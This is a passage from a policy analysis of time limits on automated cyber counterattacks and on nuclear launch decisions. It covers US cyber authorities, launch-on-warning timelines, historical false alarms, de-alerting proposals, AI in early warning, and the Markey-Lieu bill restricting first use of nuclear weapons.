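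None of these provisions sets a minimum wait or requires Congress to agree first. Another part of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. The requirement covers both offensive and defensive operations but exempts covert action. Notification after the fact can't stop a mistaken strike, though it may make officials more careful next time.

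A 2018 order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, sped up approval by letting the Pentagon and Cyber Command begin operations without first going to the White House, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. The Biden administration reviewed the order, and the second Trump administration planned to re-examine it as part of a new cyber strategy, as Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reports. Because the order is classified, outsiders can't tell how quickly a commander may act or which operations still need the president's approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says that military cyber forces respond to a major attack on critical infrastructure only when directed.

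Fattahi (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, calls the strategy released on 6 March 2026 a decisive turn towards offensive operations and notes that it came during deep cuts to the agency that helps protect civilian networks. This could make the time problem worse, since a country with weaker containment will face more attacks that it can't stop at home.

On 12 August President Trump brought private companies into the effort. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) creates a program in which vetted companies may spy on, disrupt or destroy foreign criminal groups' systems on the government's behalf. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review each operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They can't approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount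 to a use of force under international law. A company that finds it is hitting an American system by mistake must stop and report it.

This is a hold for approval with no time limit. A company that learns of an imminent attack on critical infrastructure must tell the government immediately, but the program does not permit it to strike before getting approval. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that the memorandum does not seem to authorize companies to "hack back" on their own. Ordinary anti-hacking law still applies to companies that do, and bills to relax it failed in 2017 and 2019, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump memo lets vetted US firms run offensive cyber operations abroad* (2026).

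The memorandum handles doubtful attribution less cautiously. It presumes that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly directed by one unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Military hackers who pose as criminals, as NotPetya's makers did, could therefore qualify as targets for a private company while the intelligence was still unclear. The program must check its plans with the State Department, the military and the intelligence agencies, which may catch such mistakes. Critics quoted by Infosecurity Magazine nevertheless warned of misidentified targets and escalation.

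### The case for automatic strike-back

Supporters of automatic strike-back can make three arguments. An AI-run attack may move faster than any chain of approval, so a human decision will often come too late. Disabling the attacker's system might also protect every other target, whereas containment protects only one network. And attackers who expect an immediate response can't count on a government hesitating until they have finished.

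Once a defender has contained an attack by cutting the intruder's connection, it no longer has to strike back in the next minute, which answers much of the argument from speed. Striking back also can't unlock files the attacker has already encrypted, and it may fail to recover stolen data if copies exist elsewhere. Suppose containment has worked, so waiting does little harm and L is 5, while H is 200 because a mistaken strike could damage a hospital or anger another government. Let p be the chance that the target belongs to the attacker. With q at 0.5, the threshold for p is 100 / 105, so the defender should wait unless it is more than about 95% sure of the target.

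The risk to other targets is a stronger reason to hurry, because one organization's containment doesn't protect them. But defenders can warn each other within minutes and block the same source. Automating these warnings is much safer than automating an attack, although recipients should limit what a warning can shut down, as CrowdStrike's update showed.

An automatic response would deter some attackers, but others could exploit it. An attacker who knows what triggers it can route an attack through a rival's computers so that the defender's software attacks the rival. The Olympic hackers framed North Korea even though the only likely result was confusion. They would have had far more reason to do so if the forgery could have triggered a counterattack.

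Strike-back may not be as fast as its supporters hope, either. Getting into a well-defended foreign system can take weeks or months, so removing the approval step saves little time unless someone has done that work beforehand. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a pilot program in its defense bill for 2027 that would let contractors gain and keep such access under Cyber Command's authority. Having access in advance would shorten the execution step, making an immediate strike more practical, and would give officials time before any crisis to find out what the target does and who else depends on it.

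### When the attack can be stopped only at its source

Containment sometimes fails. A hospital might need the connection the attack is using, or a power company might be unable to disconnect its controls without causing the blackout it is trying to prevent. If the harm can only be stopped at the attacker's system, people could die because of the delay.

Such cases are probably rarer than they first appear. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers went to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. A more automated grid might not have that option, so spending money on manual controls and backup connections could let operators contain some of these emergencies by ordinary means.

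In the cases that remain, the size of the response matters as much as its speed. Suppose waiting would put hospital patients at risk, so L is 100. Temporarily disabling one server might do 20 units of harm if the server was not part of the attack. With q at 0.5, the threshold is 10 / 110, or about 0.09, so the defender should act immediately on modest evidence. A broad attack on a foreign government's networks might do 1,000 units of harm if it hit the wrong country. The threshold is then 500 / 600, or about 0.83, even though the danger to patients is the same.

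The narrower action also requires less knowledge. A defender can establish that a server is directing the attack without knowing which government, if any, is behind it. Once the server is no longer doing harm, punishing any government responsible can wait for attribution.

The 2018 and 2022 provisions of US law require a finding of a systematic and ongoing campaign, which may be hard to make during the first minutes of a first attack. They may not be the only legal basis for a response, since Congress said that the 2018 provision doesn't limit the defense secretary's other authority over cyber operations. The president could authorize a duty officer in advance to disable a server if it is endangering lives, containment has failed and the effect of disabling it would be temporary. A person would still check those conditions, and anything broader would go through the normal process.

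An officer with that authority would need a list of systems to leave alone. A foreign network carrying the attack might also carry data from a rival's nuclear warning sensors, and disrupting it could lead the rival's government to think missiles were about to follow.

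## Delays before retaliating on a missile warning

A government that receives warning of incoming nuclear missiles can fire its own before any warhead lands, which is called launch on warning or launch under attack. Or it can ride out the attack, waiting until warheads have detonated before deciding whether to retaliate. The US armed forces prepare for both, and the president alone decides.

Launch on warning dates from the Cold War. An official history from 1968 suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to Soviet missiles launched from submarines, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The practice entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Chambers and colleagues say that later administrations kept the option but chose not to rely on it for deterrence.

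### From their launch to ours

Knight-Boyle, in *All the King’s Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs the American process from public documents and interviews with former officials. In a large attack by land-based missiles, it would run roughly like this:

1. **Launch and detection.** Infrared satellites see the heat of the missiles' engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the Pentagon's command center, to Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, and to NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.
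2. **First assessment.** Warning crews judge whether the launch is real and where it is heading, and tell their commanders how confident they are.
3. **Radar confirmation.** Ground radars with a range of about 3,000 miles can pick up the missiles around ten minutes after launch, depending on where they came from.
4. **The call.** Officers hold an emergency conference and bring in more senior people as the threat looks more serious. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably add the president immediately.
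5. **The decision.** The president hears the prepared strike options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase, and can choose one, ask for something else or do nothing.
6. **The order.** The president reads out a code to prove who is speaking. The command center can send the encrypted order within a minute.
7. **Missile launch.** Crews can fire land-based missiles as little as two minutes after receiving the order. Five crews share control of 50 missiles, and any two can launch them all, so three crews could refuse without stopping anything. Nobody can recall a missile in flight.

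The call may come before radar confirms the attack. Chambers and colleagues say that two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles must detect an attack before the warning system treats it as a viable threat. This rule makes the people who assess the warning wait for confirmation, but it does not bind the president. Knight-Boyle warns that a president under pressure might order a launch before the radar data arrives.

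### Why the estimates range from two minutes to twelve

Estimates of the most time a president would have to decide whether to retaliate range from two or three minutes to twelve. The lowest comes from *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, by the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of launch on warning, estimated at most ten minutes (Japan Times, 2017), and Knight-Boyle estimates less than ten. *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, by Brown and Lewis, quotes a maximum of twelve from a commission set up by Global Zero, a disarmament group that Blair helped to found. Lewis worked on both the lowest estimate and the paper that quotes the highest, which suggests that the figures measure different things.

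The table shows how a 30-minute flight can produce either answer. The numbers are illustrative and don't reproduce anyone's own calculation.

| Step | Minutes if the president gets the call early | Minutes if commanders wait for radar |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Commanders assess the warning | 6 | 11 |
| Staff reach the president and connect advisers | 4 | 4 |
| Advisers explain the options | Counted as decision time | 4 |
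| The president decides | 12 | 3 |
| The order goes out and crews fire | 3 | 3 |
| Missiles climb clear of the explosions | 4 | 4 |

Waiting for radar explains five of the nine minutes' difference, and the other four depend on whether time spent listening to a briefing counts as time to decide. The last two rows add up to seven minutes. According to the National Security Archive, a 1975 report by the research institute RAND allowed the same time between the president's decision and the missiles reaching high altitude. The earlier table of time budgets left 15 minutes for this case because it used rounder numbers and allowed less time for the missiles to climb.

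A mandatory delay of five minutes would fit into the first column. In the second, it would make launch on warning impossible.

The flight time matters even more. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 12 minutes, which would leave no time for assessing, briefing or deciding, because the other steps already take that long. Reagan wrote in his memoirs, quoted by Knight-Boyle, of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope", and he probably had such missiles in mind.

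The procedure may also hurry the president. NTI's *New Interactive* quotes Michael Hayden, a retired general and former CIA director, as saying of the launch system, "It is not designed to debate the decision." Chambers and colleagues found that the military had recently rewritten its conference scripts to make them more conversational, and they stress that the president can always decline to act. But a president who has just been woken and given a list of strike options may not see doing nothing as an option.

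### Silos create the pressure and submarines relieve it

The time pressure comes mostly from missiles in silos, which can't move to safety. Submarines at sea take longer to fire, about 12 to 15 minutes after an order, but the delay hardly matters because the enemy doesn't know where they are.

Even for silos, the loss from waiting may be smaller than it seems. The United States has about 400 missiles in silos, and Chambers and colleagues noted in 2019 that each carried a single warhead. An attacker who aimed two warheads at every silo would use 800 to destroy at most 400. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of the missiles survived. It also cites an analysis which found that the United States would have more warheads per remaining target after a Russian first strike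 than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty. These results depend on how accurate and reliable Russian warheads are, which nobody has tested against real American silos.

Submarines relieve the pressure to decide quickly only if somebody can still order them to fire. A president who expects to die within minutes, or to lose contact with the submarines, has a reason to hurry even if every submarine is safe. The United States therefore keeps aircraft that can take over from ground command centers and relay the president's order. Chambers and colleagues rank protecting these communications among the most useful ways the government could give the president more time.

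### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training scenario into a live warning computer. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Within about six minutes, officers established that the alarm was false by checking directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles.

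On 3 June 1980, US warning screens showed missiles coming from submarines, then none, then more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers dismissed the alarm within minutes, before they knew its cause, because the missile count kept changing, command posts saw different totals, and the warning sensors had detected nothing. Engineers left the system running in the hope of catching the fault. It recurred on 6 June, and they traced it to a faulty 46-cent computer chip.

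The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to disprove. Stanislav Petrov, the officer mentioned earlier who reported it as false, was on duty at a warning center near Moscow when satellites showed one American missile and then four more. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radars had detected nothing, but they could pick up missiles only later in their flight. Petrov recalled that about 23 minutes passed before he was sure the alarm was false. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

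In the American cases, the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so officers could find it by telephoning the sensor stations. In the Soviet case, the sensor itself was wrong, and the warning had to be checked against radar. A five-minute pause would have been long enough for the telephone call but too short for the radar check. Petrov also had a clue that another officer might not get, because his warning showed only a few missiles. A fault that showed 500 would have looked much more like a real first strike, and the American screens in 1979 did show a massive attack.

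A later alarm went higher up the chain of command. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket that American and Norwegian scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Brown and Lewis report that aides brought President Yeltsin the suitcase used to command Russia's nuclear forces. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the warning crews had not received the message.

Chambers and colleagues point out that Americans identified every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. This is reassuring, but serious alarms have been too rare to prove much. Figures from a 1985 thesis, cited in a 2026 analysis discussed below, show that only six alarms over several years reached a threat assessment conference, one step below the conference that brings in the president. If officers had a one-in-ten chance of failing to recognize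 each alarm as false, they would still have caught all six 53% of the time.

Correcting a false alarm can also take longer than a missile's flight. In January 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency sent the public a false missile alert, and the agency took 38 minutes to text a correction. The military had detected no missile, so there was no risk of a retaliatory launch. Knight-Boyle asks what might have happened if the alert had gone out during a crisis with a nuclear power.

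### What the missile-warning instruction allows

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, July 2026) examines the rules that Strategic Command wrote for its warning crews. The command issued the instruction in 2011 and released a censored copy in 2018 after a freedom of information request. It may have replaced some of the procedures since then.

The instruction sets different standards for different threats. Warning of an attack on North America must be "unambiguous". Warning of a shorter-range missile heading for troops abroad must above all be fast, even if that means more false reports. That tradeoff makes sense when the response is to take shelter or fire an interceptor, but it would be dangerous if a leader used the faster warning to decide on a nuclear strike.

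Hayes worries that an error could spread from one system to the other because they share satellites and ground stations. But the systems have separate reporting channels, and the instruction requires crews to cancel false reports immediately. Hayes gives no example of a regional error that set off a nuclear alarm.

In peacetime, an operator in the regional system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the button twice. The second action takes only a moment and guards against slips, not bad judgment, so little is lost by keeping it. But the site commander may drop it in a crisis or war, when an accidental report would be most likely to frighten someone.

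The check by a second kind of sensor has gaps too. The instruction rates a type of sensor "green", the best grade, if it covers at least 75% of the area from which missiles might come. Confirmation might therefore be unavailable for a launch from the rest of that area, even when the sensors are rated green. A delay rule that requires a second kind of sensor would have to provide for such launches.

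### The 2019 study for Congress

The House of Representatives originally wanted a study of how to reduce the role of launch on warning. After negotiations with the Senate, Congress asked more broadly about the benefits and risks of giving the president more time. Chambers and colleagues took up that broader question. Their 33 interviewees, who included retired heads of Strategic Command, knew the system well, but most had spent their careers in or around it. The tabletop exercises could not show how a real president would behave.

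The study describes two ways leaders can miscalculate. They may act wrongly because they believe a false alarm or misread a real attack, or they may fail to act in time. For example, a president who doubts a report that an enemy is preparing more nuclear strikes might hesitate until the enemy has launched them. A mandatory delay reduces the risk of the first mistake but can increase the risk of the second.

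Most of the study's options would leave the president free to launch quickly:

| Option | How it would help | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Watch rivals' nuclear forces more closely | Leaders could start preparing before any launch | Analysts may read too much into routine movements |
| Build better warning sensors | Crews would detect an attack sooner | The gain is only seconds or minutes |
| Write a crisis handbook and train senior advisers | Advisers would waste less time learning the procedure | Senior officials rarely have time for exercises |
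| Show the president a clear picture of the attack | The president would understand it sooner | The data behind the picture may be wrong or late |
| Make forces and communications harder to destroy | The president would lose less by waiting | Mobile missiles and new communications are expensive |
| Develop fast non-nuclear weapons | The president could respond without nuclear weapons | Rivals may build more nuclear weapons in response |

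Chambers and colleagues thought that preparing advisers and improving procedures would do the most good for the least money. If the advisers in the second column of the earlier timeline could explain the options in two minutes instead of four, the president would have five minutes instead of three. Training can't lengthen the missile's 30-minute flight, though, and an adviser may be asleep or out of reach when the alarm comes.

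The study rejected giving up prompt launch, partly because of the deterrence argument described earlier. It also said that the risk of accidental war had fallen since the government's last review in 2010, while relations with rivals had worsened. Falcone and colleagues disagree that the risk has fallen, arguing that warning systems now rely more on computers, which hackers could feed false signals, and that more countries have missiles to track. Neither side has a measured error rate to support its view.

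The study says a massive launch from the silos would almost never be the logical response to a warning, but that the option should remain because it makes an attacker less confident. These claims are in some tension, though both can be true, since an attacker may fear a response that a sensible president would avoid. But submarines already threaten devastating retaliation, so the extra deterrence has to come from whatever doubt the silos add.

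### Three ways to make retaliation wait

A president could adopt a policy of riding out an attack. Brown and Lewis propose ordering the military to assume in its plans that it will wait days or longer before any nuclear retaliation. Submarines would stay on alert to give the president time to confirm that an attack had happened, how large it was and who was responsible. The policy would cost little and could start at once. But a frightened president could abandon it just as quickly, and a rival couldn't tell whether it was real.

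Falcone and colleagues prefer "decide under attack", an idea from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once led NORAD. After a warning, the president could order a strike for later and cancel it if the warning proved false. If the president died or lost contact, the strike would go ahead, as a launch reportedly could under the Soviet Perimeter system. The arrangement removes the fear that waiting will make it impossible to respond. Falcone and colleagues concede that an enemy might fake an attack convincingly enough to provoke the order, then cut communications so that nobody could cancel it. They reply that other channels should still work, because no warheads would have landed.

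A physical delay would be harder to abandon in a moment of panic. Brown and Lewis list several such measures, which specialists call de-alerting, from simple to drastic: pinning open a safety switch in each silo, covering the silo with meters of soil, leaving submarines without electronic parts they need to fire, or storing the warheads separately. The more drastic ones would make a launch take hours or days, even if the president wanted it sooner. A rival could check for the soil by satellite but would need inspections to confirm that the switches were pinned open.

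The government could also remove the silo missiles altogether, as some of the strategists quoted by The Japan Times recommended, so that a president would feel no pressure to use them. Chambers and colleagues object that an enemy would then need to hit only a few bases, instead of hundreds of silos, to destroy most US nuclear forces on land. Submarines at sea would survive such an attack, but the United States would depend on them much more heavily, which would be dangerous if an enemy ever learned to find them.

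### The case for de-alerting and the race to restore readiness

*Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) argued that ending constant readiness would greatly reduce the chance of a mistaken launch, and illustrated the danger with a minute-by-minute timeline based on the Norwegian rocket. Two decades later, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) still called for major changes, partly to stop a president from being rushed into retaliation.

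Global Zero and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, have made a similar case. They argue that submarines can retaliate after almost any attack, so the ability to launch from silos within minutes adds little. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people, and no warning system is perfect. Even a small risk adds up over time. If the chance of a mistaken launch were one in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 5%. Defenders of the current system think the yearly risk is far lower, but the advocates could still be right if the benefit of speed is also very small.

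Both George W. Bush and Barack Obama criticized high alert levels while running for president, then kept US nuclear missiles on alert in office. The main objection to taking them off alert, given in the Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy, is that a rival would have a reason to attack before the United States had finished making them ready to launch again.

Suppose the United States and Russia each need 24 hours to make their silo missiles ready again, and Russia starts six hours earlier. For six hours, Russia can fire its silo missiles and the United States can't. Russian leaders may want to use that advantage before it disappears. American leaders, expecting this, have a reason to begin restoring readiness at the first sign of trouble, which Russia may take for preparations to attack. Chambers and colleagues add that crews who no longer practiced for daily alert would lose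 some skill and might make mistakes when the missiles returned to service.

Advocates can reply that Russia would gain little in those six hours if American submarines were still at sea and ready to fire. This reply is strong as long as the submarines are safe, but it would not hold for a de-alerting plan that also disabled them.

Countries already race to ready their forces in a crisis. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1991 and can put them back on alert or send more submarines to sea. Chambers and colleagues recommend preparing to do both. Russia and China keep most of their mobile missiles in their bases in peacetime and could disperse them. De-alerting the silos would make this existing race worse. How much worse depends on how long it takes to return the missiles to alert and how clearly each side can see what the other is doing.

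An agreement with Russia could set equal restoration times and allow inspections. Chambers and colleagues thought this might be worth pursuing, but said Russia had shown little interest and relied heavily on land-based missiles.

A policy of riding out an attack avoids most of the problem, because the missiles stay ready. For a country whose submarines can survive an attack, it looks like the best first step. Physical changes offer a firmer guarantee, but they would be much safer if both sides were inspected.

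### What AI could do with the minutes it saves

AI could save time mainly by helping to assess the data and explain the options faster. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, suggested in the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI* that AI might also give the president more time by detecting an attack sooner. But satellites already detect a launch almost immediately, and software can't change how fast a missile flies or when it comes within radar range.

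In the second column of the timeline, commanders spend about nine of their eleven minutes waiting for the radars and two judging the results. If software halved the time for both the judging and the four-minute briefing, the three minutes saved could double the president's time to decide, from three minutes to six.

The president would get those minutes only if no one else used them first. Officers might instead present a recommended strike three minutes earlier and then expect an answer three minutes earlier. That expectation would create a shortage of time like the one Amoroso and colleagues described in targeting. Commanders could also use the minutes to check the warning again, which might help the president more than a longer discussion of options.

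AI could make such checks harder. Falcone and colleagues warn that a program may show its operator only whether an attack is under way, without the radar data behind that answer. Officers exposed the 1979 error by checking the raw sensor data. An operator who couldn't see that data would have to trust the program or find another source.

Developers also have very few real attacks to train such a program on, so they would have to rely heavily on simulations built from intelligence about foreign missiles. Falcone and colleagues say that a program trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misjudge a new North Korean one. Its everyday record would be little help in detecting this weakness, because a program that reported "no attack" every day would have been right about the United States every day so far. Operators might come to trust it on that record, even though its first alarm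 would be almost entirely untested.

### Promises to keep humans in control

In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Vaddi says Britain and France adopted versions of this commitment later that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi both said humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi wouldn't call this an agreement, since each government put the same sentence in its own account of the meeting. The sentence is also narrower than the American promise, which covers the information a president receives as well as the decision.

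Congress put a similar principle into law the following month. The defense authorization act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but it didn't set up a procedure for enforcing that policy. The Pentagon's promise during its 2026 dispute with Anthropic was similar.

These commitments still allow many uses of AI. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official interviewed with Vaddi, said that banning AI entirely from nuclear command systems would be a mistake because it could greatly improve early warning. He wanted a person to make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expected that AI might make many of the decisions in the war that followed.

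None of the commitments sets a minimum time for the human decision or requires a second kind of sensor to confirm the attack first. A president could therefore approve a strike ten seconds after seeing a program's recommendation without breaking any of them.

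## Requiring Congress to approve nuclear first use

The US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, whether or not an enemy has attacked. Specialists call this power sole authority. A bill before Congress would limit it by requiring a declaration of war before the president could use a nuclear weapon first.

### How one person came to hold the decision

The directive to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki came from the War Department. President Truman let it stand, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference", according to Knight-Boyle. That changed on 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing. Groves reported in a memo that a third bomb would be ready in about a week, and George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wrote on it that nobody was to drop the bomb on Japan without the president's express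 authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

Truman wanted to restrain the military. In July 1948 he told his defense secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. That September the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to the president. The weapons had no locks then, so anyone who held one could have used it.

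Today officials defend the president's sole authority mainly as a way to respond before incoming missiles land. Blair warned that a procedure built for that speed could also let the president rush commanders into a first strike with no apparent cause.

Officers must refuse an illegal order, but Knight-Boyle points out that only a few people, at the command center and Strategic Command, would know enough to judge whether an order was legal. A crew in a silo cannot tell whether a launch order is a response to an attack. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's state of mind, told commanders to check with him or the secretary of state before carrying out a nuclear order. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave his staff a similar instruction in January 2021. Neither man had the legal power to stop a launch. In a letter to President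 Biden, the bill's sponsors cited both episodes and argued that the rules should change if such officials felt they had to break them (Office of Senator Markey, 2024).

### What the bill would require

Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced the U.S. Senate version of the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, S. 192, on 22 January 2025 with six cosponsors. Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced the House version, H.R. 669, the next day with sixteen. The two bills have the same operative clauses.

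The bill forbids spending federal money on a first-use nuclear strike. The 2017 version instead forbade the president to use the armed forces for one. Tying the rule to spending lets supporters rely on Congress's control of public money, which is its least disputed power over the military. But the government bought the missiles years ago and firing one costs almost nothing extra, so a president's lawyers could argue that a strike requires no new spending. Supporters could answer that nobody can carry out the order without paid crews and federally funded equipment.

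The bill's only exception is for a strike "pursuant to a war declared by Congress that expressly authorizes such strike". A declaration of war would therefore be enough only if Congress had also approved the nuclear strike. Congress has not declared war since 1942. It approved the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq through authorizations to use force, which would not satisfy the bill.

The bill leaves open how specific that approval must be. It could require Congress to approve each strike separately, or one general sentence in the declaration of war could be enough. In the second case, Congress could remove the wait on the first day of a war, and the president could then order strikes alone until the war ended.

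A nuclear attack counts as first use, and so needs Congress's approval, unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or certain allies. Those allies are the ones listed in the Arms Export Control Act, namely NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. In the 2017 text, reproduced in the Council for Livable World's *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use of Nuclear* (2017), the president alone determined whether the enemy "has first launched a nuclear strike" on the United States or an ally.

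The table applies both definitions to four situations and asks whether the president could use nuclear weapons without Congress.

| Situation | 2017 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors show missiles in flight and none has landed | Yes, if the president determines that the attack is nuclear | Probably not |
| A nuclear weapon destroys a US warship at sea | Probably | Doubtful, because the text covers territory and allies but does not mention forces |
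| A nuclear weapon hits the Philippines, a treaty ally | Yes | No, because the Philippines is not on the list |
| North Korea uses a nuclear weapon on Japan, and the president wants to strike China | No, because China has not launched one | Yes, on a literal reading |

The last three rows look like drafting accidents. The bill's findings quote an older law that treats an attack on American armed forces like an attack on American territory, so the sponsors probably didn't mean to leave out the warship. They surely didn't mean to let the president strike one country after an attack by another.

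Both officials must confirm the strike, and the bill names no substitutes. If an attack on Washington killed them, their deputies would have to establish that they were now in charge before the president could lawfully retaliate.

### Whether launch on warning counts as first use

Congress could not declare war during a missile's 30-minute flight. If launch on warning counts as first use, the bill therefore requires the president to wait until an attack lands before launching nuclear weapons.

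The wording favors that reading, since "has been" describes a strike that has already happened. The sponsors also replaced the word "launched", which was still in the text in 2019, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *Sen Markey, Rep. Lieu Reintroduce Bill to Require Congressional Approval* (2019). In their letter to Biden, six weeks before introducing the new version, they wrote that the president should be free to respond alone when the country "has already been attacked with nuclear weapons". Knight-Boyle notes that warning systems cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one when a missile can carry either. A defense secretary might be able to confirm before impact that such missiles were coming, but could not honestly confirm that they were nuclear.

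The other reading has some support, because in ordinary speech a strike can begin when the attacker fires. The bill's findings are about starting wars, and a president who answers a real attack is not starting one. The bill also sets no standard of evidence. If satellites and radar both showed 500 missiles on the way, the two officials might well tell the president that a nuclear strike had occurred, and no judge could review their statement before the United States launched its own missiles.

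The strict reading is probably better law, but two officials on a telephone would have to settle the question within minutes. Congress could settle it in advance. It could write "a nuclear weapon has detonated" if it wants the president to ride out an attack before retaliating, or restore "launched" and specify which sensors must detect the launch if it wants to keep launch on warning.

The choice could also affect the bill's chances of passing. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher judges that Congress is more likely to limit first strikes than to change how the United States retaliates. Members who would accept a limit on first use might vote against a bill that also ended launch on warning. But Dumbacher considers inaccurate information the main danger from AI in nuclear systems, and the strict reading guards against it better. Faulty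 software can report missiles that aren't there, so it is safer to wait for a nuclear explosion, which leaves evidence that people can check.

### Ten years without a vote

Markey and Lieu first introduced the bill in September 2016, shortly after President Obama considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first. He dropped the idea after his cabinet objected, according to *Bill Introduced to Prohibit US First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of Representative Lieu, 2016). Defense Secretary Ash Carter reportedly warned that other countries would see the promise as "a sign of weakness".

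The sponsors tried again in 2017 and 2019, and once more after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2025, Markey drafted an amendment, *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes*, that would have put the same wording into the annual defense bill, which Congress passes nearly every year and presidents rarely veto. The amendment did not become law, and supporters were still campaigning for the original bill in 2026.

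In July 2026 the bill tracker PolicySoup's *S. 192 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed the Senate version as in committee. Resistbot's August petition, *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, complained that no Republican had cosponsored either version. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

The subject became more pressing in 2026 because the United States was at war with Iran. In May, Slovic and McDermott warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that the war had increased the risk of an indefensible nuclear strike. In October, *Sign-on letter on Trump's threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026), from the disarmament campaign Back from the Brink, referred to "multiple, troubling threats" by the president to use nuclear weapons after the November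 elections. More than 200 groups then appealed to Congress to prevent such an attack, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026).

The bill does not mention AI. Its two sponsors raised AI separately in September 2026, when they asked President Trump to seek a commitment from China to keep humans in control of nuclear launches (The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026)).

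### The dispute over war powers

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. An early draft let Congress "make" war, but the delegates of 1787 changed the word to "declare" so that the president could repel a sudden attack. The division of powers has therefore always depended partly on how much time there is to respond, and the president can act alone when waiting for Congress would leave the country undefended.

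Congress's claim is strongest when the country is at peace, because a nuclear strike would then start a war. It is weaker once Congress has authorized the fighting, since commanders normally choose their own weapons and targets. Knight-Boyle thinks that restricting the president's choice during a war could raise serious constitutional problems. Greg Weaver, a former defense official she interviewed, was not very worried about a president who launched out of the blue, but he saw much less protection against one who became erratic during a war. The bill is thus on its weakest legal ground during a war, when a check may be needed most.

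For a war already under way, supporters have to rely on congressional powers other than the power to declare war. Congress funds the armed forces and makes rules for them, and it has used both powers to limit what presidents may do. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put atomic bombs in civilian custody. In 1973 Congress cut off money for combat in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. It has also criminalized biological weapons, which suggests it has the authority to ban a particular weapon even in wartime.

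These precedents help, but none settles the matter. The 1973 cutoff ended a whole campaign without restricting the choice of weapons, and presidents supported the ban on biological weapons. Congress has never denied a president a weapon that the president wanted to use during a war. The law-journal article *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021) defends a more modest law that would require the president to follow a set process of deliberation. Such a law would be easier to defend in court because the president would still make the final decision.

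The courts probably wouldn't rule in time, so the bill would work mainly through the officers who receive the order. At present they have to decide under pressure whether a strike is necessary and proportionate. Under the bill they could ask whether the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had confirmed an enemy nuclear strike and, if not, whether Congress had declared war. An officer who refused the order could cite a statute, which neither Schlesinger nor Milley could do.

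### What the war with Iran showed

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is supposed to control how wars begin. It requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to end their involvement after 60 days unless Congress approves. Both time limits start only after forces have been sent, so they would not stop a president from launching a nuclear strike, which could be over in an hour.

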